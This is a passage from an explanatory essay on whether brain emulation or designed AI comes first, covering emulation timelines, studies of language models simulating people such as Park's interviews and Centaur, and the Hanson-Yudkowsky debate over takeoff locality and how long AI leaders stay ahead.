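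### Whether AI would speed emulation up

All these dates could also be wrong because AI might do the neuroscience. Schons expects AI to be extraordinarily helpful in some places but doubts that the gains will multiply through dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling living or preserved tissue.

The memo's author starts from superintelligent AI and asks what would still take time. Tracing neurons through images and planning experiments would cost almost nothing, which leaves the physical work:

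1. Researchers grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change. Each batch needs one to three months to mature, and the whole step takes 3 to 12 months.
2. They scan at least one mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the original's, which takes 2 to 4 months.
3. They scan a human brain, which takes another 2 to 4 months.

The steps must run in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author calls six months very optimistic and thinks more than a year is realistic, though the memo's opening summary gives several years. The longer figure seems safer. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and a three-month scan four times as many, and nobody has built them. The total also leaves little time for failures, such as a team finding out that it stained for the wrong molecules after it has already destroyed the brain.

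Forecasters on Metaculus were much more doubtful. In December 2024, 49 of them gave a 1.5 percent chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, with a range from 0.1 to 30 percent. Some of the disagreement may be over definitions, since the memo's timetable starts with a superintelligence and the first AGI might be much less capable. A median of 2073 is also hard to interpret. Hardly anybody expects that year in particular, because the median combines scenarios where AI stalls and people do the neuroscience themselves with scenarios where a superintelligence does it in a year or two.

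Emulation research could also speed up AI if partial emulations help AI designers, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring AGI forward by about a day and emulation by only about a third of a month, because AI would redo most of the work anyway. The two positions are compatible if spending stays small. The memo grants that spending on the scale of the AI industry would change when emulation arrives. Presumably it would also change how much emulation research speeds up AI.

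Emulation would also arrive before it was cheap enough to be useful. The memo estimates that, at today's prices, one emulation would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. It could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for a senior professional. Metaculus forecasters gave a similar median of $7,620 for an hour of the first emulation's experience, but only 41 of them answered, and their estimates ranged from $138 to $381,000.

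Computing would close a gap of 40 to 200 times in six to nine years on the trend that Sandberg and Bostrom projected in 2008. AI is the harder competitor for emulations. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, by one estimate about a millionth of what the emulation would cost. If designed AI comes first and keeps improving, cheaper chips will help it as much as they help emulations.

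### Hanson's view now

Hanson gave his later date for emulation in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview about his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He said the necessary technologies would probably be good enough "within roughly a century". In a talk on the book, he gave roughly a century as the worst case and said the date depends on how much of the brain's fine structure an emulation has to include. Foresight Institute's *What If Cheap Emulations* (2023) summarises a workshop talk in which he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century.

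His dates for AI are less clear. The contents list for his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes a segment titled "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". If that is his own estimate, it falls within the century he allows for emulation, and it is hard to say which would come first even on his numbers.

Hanson has another argument that doesn't require ems to come first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he concedes that if one team suddenly invented AGI, software might quickly take nearly all jobs from humans, or from ems if there were any. He thinks this scenario is "pretty crazy" because innovation in computer science has been about as lumpy as in most other fields, and this would be far lumpier than anything in a long while. He argues that if AI instead improves piece by piece, plenty of tasks will be left for ems whenever they arrive. But gradual progress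 could still eventually automate every task. Ems arriving in 2100 would find work only if software had left some undone, so the argument still assumes that AI progress is slow, though not necessarily slower than neuroscience.

Some supporters of emulation have started to wonder about the timing. The programme in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023), which covers the workshop where Hanson spoke, lists a talk by Sandberg called "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?"

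### Comparing dates that are decades apart

Sandberg's model can give a rough forecast of which comes first. If human-level AI arrives in a given year, for reasons unrelated to brain research, the chance that emulation came first is the share of all the model's runs in which emulation had already arrived. Sandberg's dates count only the successful runs, which are 80 percent of the total on his main data. Across all runs, the chance is about 2 percent if AI arrives in 2040, 20 percent if in 2053, 40 percent if in 2064 and 60 percent if in 2080. If AI arrives in the early 2030s, as the memo's author thinks likely, the chance is very small, which fits the 1 percent on Metaculus. If AI arrives in 2050, the median in the Oxford survey, the chance is under a fifth, somewhat less than the quarter of that audience who expected emulation first.

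These figures probably overstate the chance that emulation arrives first. They are calculated as if the two dates were independent, but cheap computing brings both forward. In many of the runs where emulation arrives early, computers improved unusually fast, and AI would probably have arrived early too.

A forecaster can be badly wrong about when emulation will arrive and still be right about the order. Someone who expects AI by 2035 could move the emulation date from 2073 to 2050 and still expect AI first. Someone who expects AI in 2090 should think emulation more likely than not to come first under only one of Sandberg's three versions, the one fitted to his main data. Better forecasts of scanners or cell models would therefore do little to settle the order unless AI is many decades away.

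A wide gap between two median forecasts is still weak protection against a surprise, because the forecasters may all be wrong about a field in the same way. Belkin remarks in *Lena, or the road not taken* that a sensible futurist 25 years ago would have bet against seeing either digital intelligence or the measurement of whole brains in their lifetime. Belkin thinks machine learning has since delivered digital intelligence, so that bet was wrong. In Sandberg's neuroscience-limited runs, the bet against whole-brain measurement could fail in much the same way, after decades in which forecasts gave no sign of it.

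## Are language models designed minds or copies of people?

The digital intelligence that Belkin credits to machine learning consists mostly of language models, and Hanson and Yudkowsky paid little attention to anything like them in 2008. A language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns by predicting text people wrote. Its makers neither scan a brain nor work out rules for how a mind should reason and write them into the program. So anyone who claims that language models prove one side of the debate right first has to decide whether they are designed minds, copies of people or something else.

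### How a language model is made

Training starts with a very large collection of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. A training program then slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

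Text is hard to predict without knowing a lot about what it describes. A program that can follow a proof will guess its next line more easily, and one with some grasp of angry customers will better guess what an angry customer writes next. The penalty does not favour representing these things the way people do, so the network can use any method that lowers it.

At this stage the network will continue any text, including nonsense. Developers turn it into an assistant by first training it on example answers. They then ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the first network towards answers that the second scores highly. Most developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that have to pass tests. The model tries each task many times, and training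 strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts.

### Comparison with the two routes of 2008

| | Emulation of a person | Designed AI as the debate pictured it | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the makers copy | One brain's structure | No particular mind | The writing of a great many people |
| What they understand | How each part behaves | Why the design works, if Yudkowsky had his way | The training procedure, and much less about the result |
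| Where the ability comes from | The person's brain and experience | Insights built into the design, plus learning | Predicting text, then feedback and practice |
| Hardware to run it | Roughly 20,000 of today's chips, with simple model neurons | An ordinary 2008 desktop, by Yudkowsky's guess | From a laptop to a cluster, depending on size |
| Aims of the copies | The person's, until the copies diverge | Whatever goal the code contains | The same trained tendencies, with different instructions |

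An emulation copies the brain processes that produce one person's behaviour, so it behaves like that person. Developers train a language model to imitate only one kind of behaviour, writing, but they use the writing of millions of people. The model therefore has nobody's private memories. It holds more law and chemistry than any one person knows, but comparatively little of what people learn on the job and never write about. The missing job knowledge matters for Hanson's economics because he thought employees are paid largely for having learned a particular job.

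The makers of a language model have every weight and can record every intermediate number while it runs, which is a more complete record than neuroscientists can get even for a worm. Yet the makers can't tell from these numbers how the model reaches most of its answers, and researchers have to build special tools to look for recognisable concepts among them. This is decent evidence for Hanson's premise that people can run a capable mind without understanding it. It also weakens the worry that scans from an unfinished emulation would quickly teach AI designers how brains work, although an evolved brain, with its distinct regions and cell types, might be easier to interpret than a trained network.

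Language models are the opaque kind of AI that Yudkowsky objected to in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". If they are designed minds, it is only in the sense that people designed the learning procedure that produced them.

The hardware comparison favours Yudkowsky more than it may seem to. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single chip. But it isn't the human-level mind that he guessed would fit on a desktop, and it doesn't keep learning as it runs. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. Meta reports that training this one took about 7 million chip-hours, or 800 years on one chip, and Yudkowsky's guess didn't allow for that much computation.

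Copies of a language model resemble Shulman's cartel more than copies of a person would. A language model normally starts each conversation from the same saved weights, so it avoids drifting but forgets what it learned, like an em restored from a saved version. Copies with identical weights can still have different aims, because much of what a copy tries to do depends on its instructions. Two copies can argue opposite sides of a lawsuit, for example. A researcher can also tell one model to be a thousand different people and test how well it copies them.

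### Simulating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans whose mix of ages, races, incomes and politics resembled the country's. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, using a sociology project's script that covered topics from life stories to views on policing. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys, games and experiments. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole interview into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

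In the 2024 version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the simulations gave the person's own survey answer 69 percent of the time. People matched their own earlier answers only 81 percent of the time, and dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence available on how faithfully AI can copy a particular person, but stresses that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. Nobody tested whether judges, let alone friends or relatives, could tell the simulation from the person in conversation, and nobody followed the pairs over years.

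Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, running the simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and adding tests for known distortions. These are the main results, with the rate for random guessing on the survey taken from the 2024 version:

| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched | Error on personality traits (1–5 scale) | Error in economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
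| Random guessing | About 27% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, giving the model a few demographic facts about a person raises its accuracy about 33 points above guessing, and adding everything the person told the researchers raises it 12 more. Some of the 33 points come from knowing which answers are common. Even so, most of the accuracy in simulating a particular person comes from what the model has already learned about people in general. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that copies a population's writing rather than any individual in it.

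The interviews help in a fairly ordinary way, by containing the answer to about one survey question in ten and giving the model grounds to infer it in about four in ten. A participant who mentions being enrolled in school, for example, probably has no workplace supervisor. Removing 80 percent of the transcript lowered the score only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

When given only demographic facts, the simulations resembled the model more than the person. They agreed 75 percent of the time with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, and 61 percent of the time with the person they were supposed to represent. When given the interview and survey answers together, they agreed 64 percent of the time with the generic simulation and 73 percent of the time with the person.

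The simulations did worst on the economic games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and none of the prompted simulations did reliably better, however much information the model was given about the player. The simulated players leaned towards the choice that earns the most money, and adding personal information did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their own values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is involved.

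The simulations also exaggerated the results of experiments. They mostly got the direction right and ranked the five effects in nearly the right order. But the typical effect was 8.2 times too large in simulations given only demographic facts, and 4.9 times too large in those given interviews and surveys. One of the five experiments had no detectable effect on real people, but the demographic simulations showed one, while those with the interviews did not. Five experiments are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere.

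A follow-up, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), predicts the survey answers of groups instead of individuals, without interviews, using a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, against 81 and 83 percent for larger commercial models and 77 percent for a statistical model. On survey questions held back from training, its predicted split of answers was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, about one point better than using the national figure for every group, which was off by 5.6. On entirely new questions, the commercial models were more accurate, with errors of 3.3 and 3.7 points against 4.7 for the small model.

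### Centaur and its critics

Park and colleagues asked what a person would say, while Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict what people do in psychology experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They rewrote as text 160 experiments covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In one, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. In another, they watch a stream of letters and press a key when a letter matches the one two places back. Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses, keeping its original weights fixed and adding new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. The training took about five days on one chip, and they called the resulting model Centaur.

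They tested it on the 10 percent of participants whose data they had held back, using the same −log *p* penalty that trains a language model. The average penalty was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama, and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. Llama nearly matched the specialised models, which drew on decades of psychological theory, without any training on the experiments.

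The specialised models did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Binz and colleagues tried a slot-machine game with three machines, a number that no experiment in the training data had used. Centaur gave the choice people actually made a probability of about 66 percent. The specialised model gave it about 38 percent, not much better than the 33 percent for random guessing.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than it sounds, though, because the model sees everything the person has done so far. If someone has pressed the same key five times, predicting a sixth press is a good strategy that requires no psychology. In a harder test, the model plays the whole game itself and builds on its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues ran this test on three tasks. In one of them, which measures how people explore unfamiliar options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it explored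 to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) put Centaur through the same kind of test and concluded that it has not yet done for the mind what AlphaFold did for protein structure prediction, a problem AlphaFold largely solved.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understands its tasks or exploits statistical patterns in the questions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Ding comparing Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the right answer. A test with the same patterns as the training questions wouldn't reveal this, so Liu and Ding changed the multiple-choice questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A," which anyone who understood it would follow every time. According to SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability to Think Like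 Humans?*, their study found that Centaur's most notable weakness was grasping the intent behind questions. The instruction is far from anything in the training data, so the test doesn't invalidate Centaur's scores on ordinary experiments. But a real participant would have followed it easily, and Binz and colleagues had claimed to simulate participants in any experiment that can be put into words.

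A different objection is that even perfect prediction would explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that the same method would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not people produced it. Binz and colleagues reported that in a set of games Centaur predicted human strategies 64 percent of the time and an artificial player's only 35 percent of the time, and that people were also better at predicting humans. This doesn't answer the objection, because nobody had trained Centaur on artificial players. The objection would stand if a version trained on them predicted them just as well.

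Binz and colleagues give a better answer: an unexplained predictor can help people find explanations. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to explain how people choose between two products with several expert ratings. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and, in a tie, trust the best expert. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In all of them, people had followed the best expert against the majority. A rule that weighed the two considerations together was simple enough for a person to read and fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

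*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automated the process. AI agents proposed theories and designed experiments, and Centaur simulated 25 participants for each experiment. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and concluded that theories built on simulated data can generalise to humans. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also supports this approach, noting that the behaviour models like Centaur generate is often difficult to distinguish from people's, but it insists on continual calibration against human data that the model hasn't seen.

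### Why matching answers is not emulating a brain

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, quoted Max Schons saying that "in a sense, large language models are brain simulators", because they replicate some aspects of human behaviour. In his own essay, Schons wrote that they "are not brain simulators". Both times, he distinguished the models from brains because they process information with a different architecture. The two statements differ in how they use the word "simulator". By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a language model that predicts people well could count as a simulation but not as an emulation.

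*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that testing only a system's outputs can't show whether it thinks as people do. It accuses Centaur's supporters of assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of or how it is built.

This difference affects behavior. Soon after Centaur appeared, critics noticed that it can recall far more digits than a person. People forget long strings of digits because of how their memory works, and an emulation accurate enough to behave like a person would forget them for the same reason, without being trained to. A language model can access the whole string at every step. Training can teach it to make human-looking mistakes on the tasks in its data, but on other tasks its behavior reflects its underlying mechanism. The flat results in Park's economic games may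 be another example.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans. They used its internal numbers to predict the activity of brain regions in 94 people playing a game, and Centaur did better than Llama at every layer they compared. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's. The scans suggest that the model and the brain keep track of some of the same things. But the predictions for the game needed a separate formula, fitted to each person and region, to translate the model's numbers into brain activity, and each region is an average over huge numbers of neurons. Shiu's fly model passed a much more demanding test of emulation, since most of its predictions about particular neurons held up in real flies. Nobody could run that test on a language model, because it has no part that corresponds to a particular neuron.

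None of this would matter to an employer, who could use any simulation that did the job for less than a person's wage. The risk is in situations nobody has tested, where there is reason to expect an emulation, but not a simulation, to keep behaving like the person.

### Who was right about human content

Hanson still held that AI needs inherited human content, and wrote after the 2011 debate that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources" (page 497). He also thought AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Language models fit these views well. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, the neural network is an old idea, and the Llama and Centaur scores show how much the models learn about human behaviour from text.

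Yudkowsky's supporters can point to the same models. People wrote the text the models learned from, but nobody sorted it into facts or typed in rules, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. One general learning method learned from all of it, much as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2011 and despite Hanson's doubts about learning from raw data. Yudkowsky later told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson hadn't expected something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to exist, because he thought an AI would need separate training in many specific fields. Yudkowsky added that such models had simpler architectures and generalised further than even he had argued.

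Yudkowsky had claimed an earlier victory in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying any human games. He took this to mean that the right learning system gains little from centuries of human skill. Hanson answered that it was very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly without much content. The later record supports Hanson here. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole board, began by imitating recordings of human games, and language models, the most general systems anyone has built, rely on human content the most.

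Language models need both human text and the modern training method, so there may be no good way to say how much of their ability comes from each. Earlier language programs that counted short word sequences also had plenty of text, but nobody could hold a conversation with them. Without human text, the modern method has produced superb players of board games. Any percentage would depend on which of the two was there first.

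Hanson combined two claims that are better separated. He said that an AI needs human content, and that gathering it without scanning brains would be slow. Language models support the first claim but contradict the second, because people had already written down much of their knowledge and a general learner could use that text. His case for emulation coming first depended on the second claim, so he could be right that AI needs human content and still be wrong about which route would come first.

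Yudkowsky was also only partly right. The general learner he predicted was built using a method he had warned against, and it learned from the inherited human knowledge that he thought a good enough architecture could largely do without.

### Reinforcement learning since 2024

If language models resemble people because they learned from people's writing, training them less on that writing might make them resemble people less. Since late 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can mark. This training rewards any solution that passes the computer's check, whether or not a person has ever written it down.

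DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, gave the clearest example of how rewards alone can move a model away from human habits. The company first took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further by rewarding correct, properly formatted answers, with no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent, but its reasoning became less like human writing and mixed languages in ways that were hard to read. To correct this, the company added readable examples to the training of the version it released to the public.

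Park's two versions offer a rough measure of the same drift. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, language models became far more capable, and developers used far more of this training. Yet simulations based on the interview alone matched 68.9 percent of survey answers with GPT-4o and 69.4 percent with Opus 5.5. On the economic games, the correlation between simulated and real choices fell from 0.66 in the first version to no more than 0.50 in the second. When given only demographic facts, GPT-4o reproduced nearly the full spread of people's answers, while Opus 5.5 reproduced only 70 percent of it.

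This evidence is suggestive but thin. The participants' own consistency on the games went from 0.99 to 0.90, which shows that the scoring changed between the versions. The two models come from different companies and differ in much more than reinforcement learning. Training on human feedback could also narrow a model's answers. A leaning towards the most profitable choice might come from practising getting the right answer millions of times, but it might equally come from the economics textbooks in a model's training text.

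Two facts limit how far reinforcement learning can undo the copying. First, it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces some of the time, and the human text supplies those first attempts. A model that has never seen mathematics would rarely stumble on a correct proof to reward. Second, pushing a model back towards people takes little compute. Centaur's training took five days on one chip. Park and colleagues trained a small model on their participants' own answers, which removed a median of 69 percent of the distortions they measured in simulations based on demographics, more than Opus 5.5 did with the same interviews and surveys in its prompt. The small model still failed at the economic games, where it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone and erred towards generosity.

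Language models are therefore probably most like copies of people in their opinions, manners and general knowledge. They are probably least like copies in skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a model can go beyond anything people wrote. Researchers could test this by running Park's interviews on one model at each stage of its training, before feedback, after feedback and after practice on tasks. Stronger evidence for Yudkowsky would be a system that learned from rewards alone and still matched people across most kinds of work. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't come close to that, because its model had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text before it received any rewards.

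## How AI development has spread since 2012

DeepSeek published R1 about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether rivals could follow a leader so closely. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have incompatible architectures, so one project's improvements would stay inside it and build on each other. Hanson expected ideas to leak and competitors to advance more or less together.

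Nobody can fully test either view until a takeoff happens, but companies have been competing to build better AI for well over a decade. The modern race dates from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed other programs at recognising images and drew much of the field towards neural networks.

### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in October 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his position. He made two points about takeoff in addition to his argument about human Go knowledge.

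Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as a case of a single laboratory pulling ahead without help from a wider market. He understood Hanson to expect that adapting AI to any field would take many components from many specialised companies, but AlphaGo Zero needed very few. Earlier versions used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and passed the best humans after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, that was because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

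He also noted that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. The programs had not redesigned themselves, so he concluded that something resembling foom doesn't even need self-improvement. He added that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

Hanson replied that the issue was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another. Most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so he didn't expect the team that found the last missing tool to outgrow the world either. He granted that nobody could easily prove him or Yudkowsky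 wrong.

Yudkowsky's point about the laboratory has held up poorly. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on the same method, so DeepMind's expertise protected its lead for well under a year. His point about speed has held up better, at least for games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report that the best AI models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Hanson's answer applies here too, since this evidence comes from one game.

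Hanson also said that the complexity of the strongest and broadest AI systems would count as evidence, even if those systems were far below human level. Language models are the broadest systems so far, and their general design is simple. Nearly all their complexity is in the billions of weights that training sets automatically. This is a problem for Hanson's picture of an industry of specialised suppliers, because one company's training run produces most of the detail that he expected many firms to contribute. That company may not stay ahead, though, since its rivals can buy similar chips, collect similar text and do a similar training run.

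### The 2023 scoring

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous LessWrong author 1a3orn (2023) tried to work out which man had predicted better. To avoid picking only the best or worst remarks, 1a3orn took claims only from the 2013 book and judged only those on which the 15 years since the 2008 dispute had provided strong evidence. 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by events than someone who believed Yudkowsky. 1a3orn admitted to skimming parts of the book and thought the most likely mistake was missing a major prediction.

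| Claim, as Yudkowsky would put it | Whom 1a3orn favoured | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Leading AI systems have no use for its knowledge |
| Designed AI will come before emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI is well on its way, but both men gave very broad dates |
| AIs can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Researchers routinely reuse and combine trained networks |
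| Improvements to one project rarely help another | Hanson | Most projects use the same basic architecture |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress has depended on vastly more computing |
| Human content matters little given the right architecture | Unclear | Game-playing programs and language models point in different directions |
| Simple architectures generalise widely | Not scored | Yudkowsky probably never clearly claimed it |

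1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better, and that a reader who weighted the topics differently could reasonably get anything from a tie to an easy win for Hanson. Counting verdicts is a poor way to judge the dispute over locality, because the verdict on Cyc has almost nothing to do with it. The claims about shared content, shared improvements and computing power matter most, and commenters disputed the verdicts on all three.

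### Can AIs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs, built by the same programmers, that each see an apple for the first time (page 278 of the book). If they form their concepts independently, he argued, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He thought sharing thoughts would be even harder between AIs with different architectures, and might get harder as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson answered that new technologies begin in a confusing variety of styles and then converge on whatever works, partly because popular designs attract more users and suppliers (pages 339 to 340).

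By 2023, according to 1a3orn, AI had converged on neural networks and, to a very great extent, on one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. One commenter objected that the transformer dominates for commercial reasons and not because it is the best design. This objection does little to weaken Hanson's case, because he had predicted that commercial forces would lock in a popular approach.

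1a3orn also argued that trained networks are fairly easy to combine. Researchers can attach a network trained on images to a language model without retraining either from scratch. They can also average the weights of two versions of the same image generator and get a sensible blend. Commenters replied that averaging works only if the two networks started from the same weights and shared their early training. They also pointed out that companies usually train a new language model without reusing the old one, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

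Others mentioned distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Hobbyists were already using text from GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's Llama. One commenter suggested that there is little to trade between language models anyway, because they were all trained on much the same text.

Yudkowsky was right that two separately trained networks can't directly exchange what they have learned. This matters less than he thought, because language models can put much of it into text that another model can learn from. A rival with access to the leading model's answers can train on them without the leader's cooperation. This method, called distillation, is therefore closer to the leaks that Hanson expected than to the trade in knowledge that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

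The argument over shared improvements depends on what Yudkowsky meant by an AI's source code. 1a3orn took him to mean the design, and noted that a better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. A commenter thought the modern equivalent of a mind's source code is its weights, and that changing one network's weights does nothing for another. Both readings are defensible, and whether improvements spread depends on how AI systems eventually improve themselves. If they find better training methods, as human researchers do, rivals can copy those methods once they learn of them, but the gains are easier to keep private if each system improves mainly by adjusting its own weights. By 2011 Yudkowsky had relaxed his position slightly and acknowledged that chess programmers had benefited from one another's techniques (page 663).

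### Computing power

Yudkowsky allowed that a large agency might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the outset, but he found this case hard to analyse because he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms" (page 628). 1a3orn called Yudkowsky's expectation that algorithms would matter far more than hardware one of his clearest mistakes. AlexNet used existing ideas, and its main advantage was that it ran on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much bigger network in a week.

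In the comments, 1a3orn estimated that from 2012 to 2020 algorithms became 44 times more efficient, while the computing used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 percent of the combined gain came from computing. The 44-fold figure measures only the drop in arithmetic a program needed to match AlexNet, and one commenter doubted that it reflected general progress. Another cited estimates for computer vision in which algorithms cut the necessary computing by 1.3-fold to tenfold a year while computing grew fourfold a year, a range wide enough that it could support either side of the 2008 dispute.

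Some commenters thought researchers had mainly lacked ideas. One argued that if researchers in 2008 had been sent the transformer paper, they would have got a long way on the hardware of the time, whereas with modern chips but no paper they would still have had many years of work to do. This is plausible, but as the commenter partly conceded, researchers would still have needed much bigger computers to get much out of the paper.

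This table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the increase. The last column assumes that a 2008 desktop computer could do 100 billion operations a second, which is generous for its main processor. A top graphics card would have cut the times about tenfold.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations in training | Score on Epoch's index | Time on a 2008 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | 160 million years |
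| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 21 million years |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | 1.8 million years |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | 3.1 million years |

Epoch rates its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used over seven times as much computing as OpenAI and got a slightly weaker model. Eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek matched it, within the margin of error, using about a seventh as much computing as OpenAI had. Better methods, or learning from stronger models' answers, must have made up the difference. So computing was necessary but didn't determine who was ahead, which gives the commenters some support.

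None of this refutes Yudkowsky's guess about desktops, which was about running a mind, not training one. He later told Ngo that the reliance on enormous computing was "due to cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, and evidence from existing AI could not disprove it.

The amount of computing AI requires affects locality in two opposing ways. A project in a basement can't quietly overtake everyone if it first needs a data centre, and people would probably notice it trying to get one. But when development is this expensive, only a few companies can lead, and each is already large enough to run a great many copies of its own model.

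### How long the leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI's index combines more than 50 benchmarks, and a model takes the lead when it outscores every earlier one. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Hanson had guessed that the first successful em project would have a lead of about a year at most, which is close to GPT-4's. From then through June 2026, another 17 models led, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

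Seven weeks understates how long a company leads, because companies often replace their own leading model with a better one. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December, and led for 194 days without a break with these two models. It then led for another 216 days, from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best model from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two periods of a few weeks each when Google led.

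A company could therefore stay first for a long time, but only by a small margin. Less than seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored within a third of a point of it. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, so the exact dates of these changes mean little.

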